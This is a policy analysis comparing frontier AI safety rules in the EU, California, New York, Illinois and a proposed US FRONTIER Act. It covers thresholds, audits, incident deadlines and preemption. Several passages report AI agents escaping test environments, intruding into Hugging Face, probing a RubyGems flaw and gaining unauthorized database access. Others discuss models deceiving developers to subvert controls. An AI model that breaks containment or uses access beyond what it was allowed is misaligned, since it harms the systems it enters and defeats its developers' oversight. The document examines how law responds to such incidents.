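OpenAI handled less damaging cases differently. In September, independent security researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. They said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the other claims. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the company had filed no formal incident report. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, and notes that the law isn't clear about how severe an incident must be to qualify.

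Accounts conflict on another case, in which OpenAI's agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv wrote in September that OpenAI had not reported it, while The Next Web says the Commission confirmed that it had. The company may have filed late. The Next Web points out that nobody had shown any measurable harm, and the code sets no clear deadline for reporting a model that behaves in unintended ways without hurting anyone.

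The exact deadlines therefore seem to have helped with the most serious known case, which at least produced a formal report, but not with the doubtful ones. Shorter deadlines wouldn't have made OpenAI report the RubyGems case if it believed that no serious incident had occurred. A duty to report every case where a model leaves its test environment would be easier to check and would capture warning signs before harm occurs, but it would also give a small office more reports to read.

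### Can the Act reach a test that goes wrong?

The Act exempts research, testing and development on models not yet on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes from a supposedly closed test. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) concludes that the intrusion probably falls outside the reporting rules. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) considers it reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

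The disagreement is partly about which model was responsible. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. According to The Next Web, OpenAI attributed the intrusion mainly to an internal research model that it had never released. The code calls for signatories to report incidents along a model's "entire" lifecycle, including development before release. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the law, and a voluntary code can't extend the law to activity that the Act exempts. A detailed duty may therefore not cover the most dangerous models before they are released.

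The Commission has nevertheless pursued both cases. It convened its scientific panel on October 9 for a special meeting on loss of control. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarized by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. One question in the first requests was whether companies run models in environments the models can't break out of.

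Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The sources suggested that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. On that theory, the Commission would rely on Article 55's general duty to assess and reduce risk, which might cover conduct that the incident deadlines miss. The companies could argue that this duty was too general to tell them how secure a test environment had to be.

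## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have put their detailed frontier AI safety obligations in statutes, whereas most of the detail in Europe is in a voluntary code. The three state laws cover almost the same companies, because they all use a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations and reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million of annual revenue. Their reach is therefore too similar to explain why California allows 15 days to report a serious incident while the other two allow 72 hours, or why only Illinois requires an outside audit.

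### The bill that California's governor vetoed

California legislators first passed a more demanding bill in 2024, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (AGORA, 2024). It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered companies that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed both compute thresholds by regulation.

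Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against sophisticated attackers, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The bill didn't specify which tests the protocol should include, but the protocol had to have "sufficient detail and specificity" for an outsider to readily tell whether the developer had followed it. The developer also had to describe six things "in detail", such as the conditions for a shutdown, and record its tests well enough for others to repeat them.

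Under the bill, a developer could not have released a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing mass casualties or comparable harm. Courts would have had to decide what that standard meant, as with Diver's unreasonable-risk rule for pilots. The bill's procedures were much more specific: a yearly independent audit from 2026, a yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior officer, and incident reports within 72 hours. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's auditing rules and its guidance on developers' duties. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of compute, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million.

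In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it held large models to strict standards even for basic functions, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings. Covering small but dangerous models would have extended the bill to more developers, while exempting harmless uses would have narrowed it.

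Newsom agreed that companies must adopt safety protocols and that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe. A year after vetoing SB 1047, he signed a law with the same compute threshold, but its full duties did not apply to well-funded start-ups that SB 1047 would have covered. The new law did not fix the problem he had described, but it was much easier to comply with. This suggests he cared more about the size of the burden than the choice of threshold, although the expert report he commissioned after the veto may also have changed his mind.

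### SB 53 and its two tiers

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), SB 53 was the first state bill on potentially catastrophic AI risks to become law. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

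The lower tier covers all frontier developers, meaning those that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires them to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. The report gives the company's website and contact details, the release date, the supported languages and output types, the intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Most of this would fit on one page. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, and they must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report serious dangers.

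Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, must do considerably more:

- They must publish a safety framework on ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights, and risks from using models inside the company. They have to follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification.
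- Their transparency reports must summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.
- They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use. The default is every three months, but a company can specify another reasonable schedule.
- They must let safety staff raise concerns anonymously, and update them monthly on what the company is doing about those concerns.

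The division fits the idea that paperwork requirements can cover more companies than demanding ones can. But SB 53's civil penalty, up to $1 million per violation, applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law without risking that fine. New York and Illinois later limited their penalties to large developers too. California's fine is modest even for a large company. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would risk at most 0.01% of it per violation, compared with up to 3%, or $300 million, under the EU's AI Act.

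Earlier versions of SB 53 were stricter. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the changes legislators made to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the bill covered. The state's Department of Technology can now only recommend changes to the legislature.

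These amendments are evidence against a simple tradeoff between specificity and reach. Applying the full duties to fewer companies should have made detailed requirements such as audits easier to keep, but legislators reduced both reach and specificity. The rest of the industry also stayed involved despite the narrow coverage. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and the state's Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wanted further amendments. Anthropic, which the bill would cover, supported it.

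### Following a framework the company wrote

Under SB 53, a company must explain how it approaches each of the ten subjects and then do what it wrote, but the law doesn't prescribe tests. Part of the reason, according to the law's findings, is that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information.

Relying on these frameworks also meant that the state did not have to choose safety methods itself, which it was poorly placed to do. The expert report by Bommasani and colleagues had recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Companies choose the methods and publish the evidence because they hold much of the technical knowledge, and the government checks that evidence. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends this choice by arguing that the field still lacks agreed standards for dangerous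 behavior. Schuett and colleagues gave similar advice in 2024, although they expected regulators to supervise closely while the rules remained general.

SB 53 provides much less of that supervision. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, also quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough".

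SB 53 also gives developers a reason to promise less. Anthropic once missed its own evaluation deadline by three days. A similar failure could now violate the law, so a company can best limit its legal risk by setting a longer deadline or none at all. However, a large frontier developer that makes a material change to its safety framework must now justify it publicly, which xAI and Google DeepMind did not do in 2025. The law doesn't require the justification to be convincing.

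In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection backed a firmer version of the bill, which would have required companies to disclose when a model exceeded one of their capability thresholds and document what they did about it. The final law requires only summaries of the risk assessments and their results. A company might disclose a crossed threshold there, but it has more freedom over how to present it.

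### New York starts from California's text

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December with a memorandum complaining that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Schuett and colleagues thought that a few rich companies could manage vague duties. Hochul seems to have disagreed, or to have used vagueness as an acceptable justification for weakening the bill.

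Governor Hochul had opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislators then bargained for measures that went beyond California's. She signed the resulting amendment on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Copying also made a detailed law easier to write. In Kaplow's framework, California had already done most of the work of drafting the rule, so New York could concentrate on the parts it wanted to change.

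Illinois used the same template for SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026. The table compares it with SB 53 and the amended version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Trained or began training a model above 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
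| Large frontier developers | Also had over $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting affiliates | Same | Same |
| Safety framework (large developers) | Publish and follow it; describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects | Publish and follow it; describe "in detail" how the company "handles" the same ten | Publish and follow it; California's wording |
| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or reasonably believing, that an incident occurred | 72 hours from having facts that support a reasonable belief |
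| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | Same | Same |
| Recipient of ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management and homeland security agency, and the Attorney General |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly, for large developers |
| Rulemaking power | Only to accept equivalent federal rules on incident reports | General power to implement the law, including extra reporting duties | No general power |
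| Maximum fine (large developers) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |

Law firm summaries don't always match the statutes. For example, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives a cap of $1 million per violation, but New York allows up to $3 million for each violation after the first. This section takes Illinois's general start date from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

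Smaller differences also affect how exact the duties are. A California company can choose its own schedule for submitting assessments of internal use, while New York must approve the schedule. Illinois requires companies to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which makes them easier to compare. New York's act has no whistleblower protections like those in the other two.

### Faster deadlines for the same few incidents

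New York and Illinois cut the normal reporting time by four-fifths but kept California's definition of a critical safety incident. Theft or alteration of model weights, or loss of control of a model, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk. Deception by a model is the only category that requires no harm. The model must deceive its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

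None of the three states would require a report of the theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody had yet been hurt, while the EU's code calls for one within five days. The Hugging Face intrusion caused no known injuries, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if its models had deceived the company in the way the law describes.

Unlike SB 53, SB 1047 would have treated a theft of weights or a critical failure of technical controls as a reportable incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. Legislators revising SB 53 deliberately limited several categories to events that result in actual harm. A state that wanted early warnings would gain more from restoring the wider definition than from shortening the deadline further, but companies would then have to judge whether an event had increased the risk.

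### Regulations and fees in New York and Illinois

The statutes may not stay equally detailed, because New York's office can write regulations to implement its act. The act's suggested subjects include information after an incident, plans and protocols for sharing information, and the delivery of frameworks to the office. The office probably couldn't prescribe a test for biological weapons, because the act doesn't require any particular tests. But it could define "in detail", and California's agencies have no comparable power.

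From January 2027, New York and Illinois also bar large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a statement of their owners, addresses and contacts and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. An agency that charges its costs to the companies can hire more reviewers as more companies come under the law. This weakens one reason to expect a tradeoff between specificity and reach, the shortage of staff, though money alone doesn't create people with the right expertise. The costs could also fall heavily on each company if very few register.

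### Illinois's yearly audit

In the Illinois compliance audit, an independent third party checks whether the company has substantially met the law's requirements on frameworks and transparency, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor doesn't have to assess the framework's adequacy, meaning whether it would keep catastrophic risk low. Congress is now discussing assessments of that kind. A company that promises one evaluation a year and runs it can pass this part of the Illinois audit even if the evaluation is poor.

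The law specifies the audit in some detail. The auditor must have demonstrated competence and experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not tie payment to the result. The company must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, but it can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor's signed report describes any material departures from the requirements, assesses the company's internal controls, and explains the method and the evidence. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

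Several passages of the Illinois law closely follow California's SB 1047, including one about whether the company has given senior staff the authority to ensure compliance, but Illinois left out some of the earlier bill's checks. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General obtain the unredacted audit report on request, while Illinois gives officials access to a redacted version. SB 1047 would also have required a state agency to write binding rules for audits. Illinois refers instead to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Few of these exist yet for AI safety frameworks because auditing them is so new, so the first auditors will have to decide much of what the duty means.

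Illinois could add this audit partly because its legislators didn't have to decide what makes a model safe. The company writes the framework, and the auditor checks whether the company followed it. Large developers can also afford the audit. At an illustrative price of $1 million, it would cost the smallest company in the upper tier 0.2% of its revenue. Some developers had also accepted the idea already. A few months before the Illinois bill passed, Anthropic promised a yearly outside check of whether it followed its main procedures.

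These reasons also apply to California, whose law covers the same rich companies and also relies on frameworks they write themselves, yet its legislators dropped the audit. Narrow reach may make an audit practical, but in California opponents wanted it removed and the bill's supporters gave it up. In Illinois the audit had support from both parties. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) classifies the bill's sponsorship as broadly bipartisan. Its Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, argued that the state should act before a preventable catastrophe, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Pritzker blamed Congress's inaction on special interests that profit from an unregulated industry, the Daily Herald reported.

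The audits start in 2028 because the requirement they check, Illinois's duty to have a framework, starts on the same day. The delay also gives audit firms time to hire people who can do the work. It is harder to justify as time for companies to prepare, since large developers have had to publish and follow frameworks in California since January 2026. A company that crosses the revenue threshold later has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

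*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists a Massachusetts Senate bill and a Michigan House bill among the state proposals built around published safety frameworks. Massachusetts could go further, since a provision pending in its Senate would add independent evaluation. If the evaluators had to test the models or judge the safeguards, their job would be harder than an Illinois auditor's, and the state would need a much clearer idea of what counts as a good evaluation.

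### How many companies the laws cover

California does not require companies to register, so there is no official list of the companies its law covers. The closest guide is from 2024, when the Commerce Department estimated that no more than 15 companies would have to report under a threshold of 10^26 operations for models or a separate threshold for computing clusters. The number with both a frontier model and more than $500 million in revenue was presumably smaller. Both numbers may have grown since then, given Kumar and Manning's forecast for models above 10^26 operations.

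New York and Illinois will each have to publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed statements. Unless Congress overrides the state laws before then, the lists will provide the first official count of large frontier developers. They will not show how many smaller frontier developers there are, since only large ones have to file.

California's legislature expected SB 53's coverage to need revision. It acknowledged in the bill's findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. The Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this. These criteria favor simple thresholds like compute over the assessment of "actual risks"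 that Newsom seemed to want in 2024.

### What SB 53 has produced so far

Companies' legal documents, such as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, are the most visible result. They give the Attorney General a fixed text to enforce.

The public can see much less about incidents. Reports to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from California's public records law, and so are companies' assessments of internal use. From January 1, 2027, the office will publish anonymized summaries, and the Attorney General will report on what whistleblowers have disclosed. If few incidents become public before then, it could be because few met the narrow definition, because companies failed to report some, or because the state received reports it may not disclose. Enforcement is also hard to judge, because only the Attorney General can seek the law's civil penalties and much of the relevant evidence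 is confidential.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, is the fullest assessment so far. Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step and note that New York and Illinois have followed it. They write that since SB 53 passed, models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases, so risks once hypothetical are now documented. They want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

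The assessment isn't entirely independent. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, also co-wrote the California report that proposed "trust but verify". One contributor has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic. They know the law unusually well, but they have reasons to want its approach to succeed.

Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in safety frameworks among the choices California makes at the start of implementation. SB 53 doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services the power to set that level by regulation. The Attorney General could sue a company for publishing a framework too thin to describe its approach, and a court would then have to decide how much detail the law requires.

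## The three tiers of the proposed US FRONTIER Act

An Illinois auditor will check whether a company follows its own safety framework, even if the framework is poor. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have outside experts judge the framework itself, but only at the largest developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026. It sorts frontier developers into three tiers, each covering fewer developers and imposing more duties than the last.

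Obernolte and Trahan began with a much broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which they released in June and which ran to nearly 300 pages. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it proposed a three-year preemption of state AI laws, meaning that federal law would override them. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it. Under the draft, private organizations licensed by CAISI, the government's AI testing center, would have audited frontier developers. Some in the industry objected, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

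The July bill dropped most of the draft, narrowed the preemption, and reserved the most intensive review for the largest companies. California's legislators had given up outside audits even as they narrowed SB 53. Obernolte and Trahan kept a more demanding review and applied it to fewer companies, as one would expect if detailed duties depend on narrow reach. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, cosponsor Scott Franklin praised the bill for focusing on a "handful of companies."

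### What each tier adds

The bill defines a frontier developer much as the state laws do, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. To fall into the upper tiers, a company must also meet both a revenue test and a spending test, each covering the previous 36 months and including affiliates.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
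|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No test | No test | A public report on each new or substantially modified model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | A published safety framework; a yearly compliance audit; regular summaries of risks from internal use; registration and a fee |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | A continuing adequacy assessment by a licensed outside organization |

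Each tier keeps the duties of the tiers below it. The states' $500 million revenue test covers a single year, so a company that spends heavily on research but has few customers is more likely to count as large under the federal bill.

The duty to report incidents applies to every frontier developer and is stricter than the state versions. A company would have to report any unauthorized access to a model's weights and any loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face intrusion might have qualified as a loss of control, but the bill doesn't define that term, so it is unclear which events would start the 72-hour reporting deadline. The fines also apply to every tier, unlike those in the states. They can reach $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a report 30 days late could cost a company up to $30 million.

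The model report is less demanding for the lowest tier. It covers the same basic facts as California's transparency report, plus any catastrophic risk assessments the company carried out under its safety framework. A company in the lowest tier doesn't need a framework, so it may have no assessments to report.

Large developers would have to cover nine subjects in their frameworks, much like the ten in the state laws, and their yearly audit would closely resemble the one Illinois requires. The main difference is that a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks and would review them at least once a year. The frameworks could therefore become much more specific than the bill, depending on who holds the office.

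### Who judges the largest developers

Each very large developer would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

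This leaves a lot to judgment. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $5 billion a year and might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. An IVO that put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 a year would calculate an expected annual loss of $100 million and approve the safeguards. Another that put it at 1 in 100 would calculate $10 billion and reject them. Nobody can yet measure such chances well, and the bill doesn't prescribe a method for estimating them.

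The Act doesn't prescribe any tests. An organization that wants a license proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and explains how it will keep them up to date. The Under Secretary must find every part of the plan adequate before granting the license, and would also write regulations setting minimum requirements for assessments. Any detail about testing would come from those regulations or from the organizations' plans.

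The bill is far more exact about procedure. The IVO must report at least every six months, to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. The company then has 14 days to explain how it will carry out any recommended corrections, and the IVO has seven more days to give a signed opinion on whether the response is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must send its formal response to the Under Secretary and publish a summary of the findings with a redacted copy. If the IVO decides between reports that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to report that. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

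The company must describe what it will do about the recommendations, but the bill doesn't expressly require it to adopt them. Commerce would write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory.

An IVO must prove its independence from the AI industry, but companies choose the IVOs that assess them. If the top tier contained five companies, each would make up a fifth of the IVOs' market, and an IVO might hesitate to give bad news to such a large client. Covering few companies makes it easier to find enough qualified assessors, but it may also make those assessors more dependent on each company.

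The threat of losing its license pushes an IVO in the other direction. The regulations must provide for revoking the license if models the IVO verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the company failed to fix it. But IVOs would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so disciplining them would depend heavily on Commerce. The government's audit office would report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence.

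### Emergency orders for any tier

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict any frontier developer's model, including one that the company only trains or uses internally. The Secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that is "present or impending". The Act defines catastrophic risk much as the state laws do.

A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too urgent. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The order lapses within 45 days unless a final order replaces it. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding. Courts could review only final orders, apart from constitutional claims. A company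 that disobeys an order could face fines of $10 million a day, and people who disobey willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

These provisions are detailed even though they cover every tier, probably because most of the detail limits what the government may do. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only under these provisions. Officials who wanted to use export controls, as they did against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June, would need another justification.

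### Five invented developers

The five companies below are invented. All the money figures cover 36 months.

| Developer | Operations used for largest model | Revenue | AI development spending | Status under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 5 × 10^26 | $40 billion | $60 billion | Very large |
| Birch | 2 × 10^26 | $900 million | $2.4 billion | Large |
| Cedar | 4 × 10^26 | None | $12 billion | Lowest tier |
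| Dogwood | 8 × 10^25 | $8 billion | $11 billion | Not covered |
| Elm | 1.5 × 10^26 | $30 billion | $7 billion | Large |

Cedar has spent five times as much as Birch and trained a model with twice the compute. But it has no revenue, so the Act would not require it to have a safety framework or an audit. A real company could be in this position if it raised billions from investors before selling anything. Cedar would still have to report incidents, and the Secretary could stop it from releasing a model.

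Dogwood meets both financial tests for the top tier but has no duties under the bill, because its largest model is below the compute threshold. The Secretary couldn't use the bill's emergency powers against it. If Dogwood put a little more than 2 × 10^25 further operations into that model, it would go from no duties to all of them, though it would have at least 90 days to arrange its framework, audit and IVO.

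Elm might be a retailer that trained one large model for its own use. Its revenue is six times the top tier's minimum, but it spends too little on AI to need an IVO. The bill requires a company to meet both the revenue and AI spending thresholds, which spares companies like Elm and also lets Cedar stay in the lowest tier.

### The case for leaving out tests

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier AI. He considers its lack of technical standards one of its main strengths. A test written into a statute today could soon set the wrong level or measure the wrong thing, and Congress would have to amend the law to replace it. An IVO could update its methods without an amendment.

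King also expects competition to improve the assessments. The idea goes back to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which the government sets goals and licensed private regulators compete to achieve them. King argues that no company wants an assessor with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. That is probably true, but a company may also prefer a lenient assessor, and only the licensing rules would stop IVOs from competing on leniency.

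He defends the tiers on the grounds that checking whether a company followed its framework takes less work than judging whether the framework is good enough. Similarly, a professor can quickly see whether a student answered the question, but takes much longer to judge whether the argument is sound. Dozens of firms could probably have a compliance audit, but there may be enough experts for only a few adequacy assessments.

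King would instead put a company in the top tier if it passed either the revenue test or the spending test. That would include Cedar, but also Elm, whose revenue comes mostly from other business. A spending test alone would cover Cedar but not Elm.

King also objects that the Under Secretary may raise the compute threshold but never lower it, so more efficient training could take equally dangerous models out of the bill's coverage. The same restriction applies to the revenue and spending thresholds, and it fits badly with the bill's instruction to set each threshold so that it includes the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk. He would let the compute threshold move both ways or, better still, have the bill also cover models that score high enough on official tests of dangerous abilities.

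The sponsors may have wanted to reassure smaller companies that an official couldn't extend the law to them. The Under Secretary's power to raise the threshold also helps as more models exceed a fixed line. But unlike the European Commission, the Under Secretary couldn't respond to efficient models by lowering the threshold or designating a model below it.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

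King objects to the details of the tests. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) raise a broader question, whether a model's compute should decide who is covered at all. They propose regulating large AI developers as companies. Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

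They argue in part, as others have, that training compute has become a worse guide to capability and is hard to define. Their main example is o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It beat many frontier models at coding and was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. They also ask how a legislature should count compute when one model invents a better design for another.

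Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some of the danger lies outside any one model. A company could let a foreign government steal an important training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model. They compare AI developers to banks, which regulators supervise as institutions because one failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Product-by-product approval suits drugs better because they change little after manufacture.

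Regulating the company also makes some duties easier to write. A rule that requires a report on each new model has to define "new", which is hard because companies constantly adjust and combine their models. A rule could instead require a company to report at regular intervals on whatever it has discovered across all its systems. The FRONTIER Act combines these approaches. Its model reports depend on what counts as a "substantial modification", which Commerce would have to define by regulation, while IVOs would assess the whole company at least every six months.

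If the five invented companies spread their spending evenly over the three years, the $1 billion trigger would cover Alder, Cedar, Dogwood and Elm. It would not cover Birch, which would average $800 million a year. The trigger would cover both companies that fit badly in the FRONTIER Act's tiers, although spending is also only a proxy for risk.

Companies might evade a spending threshold by dividing their spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat such entities as one business, and that evasion would be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier (five to ten in the United States, by their estimate). The FRONTIER Act counts affiliates' revenue and spending to prevent this kind of evasion.

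Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that their approach would miss dangerous models from smaller companies. If many firms could build a model that helps make biological weapons, rules that cover only the largest spenders would miss much of the risk. They think society would still need such rules for the most advanced systems and would also have to make its infrastructure more resilient. They admit that "we do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate everything behind the frontier.

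They argue for narrow coverage partly because the government is short of expertise. They don't conclude that narrow coverage should bring detailed duties, and they consider it compatible with anything from basic disclosure to supervision like that of nuclear plants. They also discuss hybrid triggers that combine a compute threshold with a spending test. The FRONTIER Act's upper tiers work roughly this way, so they still don't cover a company like Dogwood, which has huge resources but a model below the compute threshold.

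### Preemption reaches further than the duties

The federal duties would apply only to developers above 10^26 operations, but the preemption clause would cover anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on any of these developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children, and enforce general laws that don't target AI developers.

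A state therefore couldn't require Dogwood to report the theft of its model weights, even though the federal law wouldn't require it either. The three state laws use the same compute threshold as the federal law, so Dogwood wouldn't lose any existing duty under them. But if smaller models became dangerous, states couldn't respond by lowering their thresholds for reporting or auditing, and the Under Secretary couldn't lower the federal one.

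The meaning of "new" is also unclear. King describes the clause as overriding new state laws, which might leave existing ones in force. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at closely related state laws, and names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The sponsors' account better fits their promise of a single national standard, but a court might read the word differently.

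### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices. The draft treated models above 10^25 operations as frontier models, the same threshold as the EU's and a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. Dogwood's model would be at eight times the draft's threshold.

David Sacks, the adviser who had helped keep the June executive order voluntary, objected that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. Forecasts for the EU's identical threshold support his concern about growth, with a median of 165 models above it by the end of 2028. But even if each model came from a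 different company, 165 companies would be far fewer than most of Silicon Valley.

Safety advocates thought the draft was too weak. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, but they could certify themselves and wouldn't need a license or have to meet a set standard. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Bullock had called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

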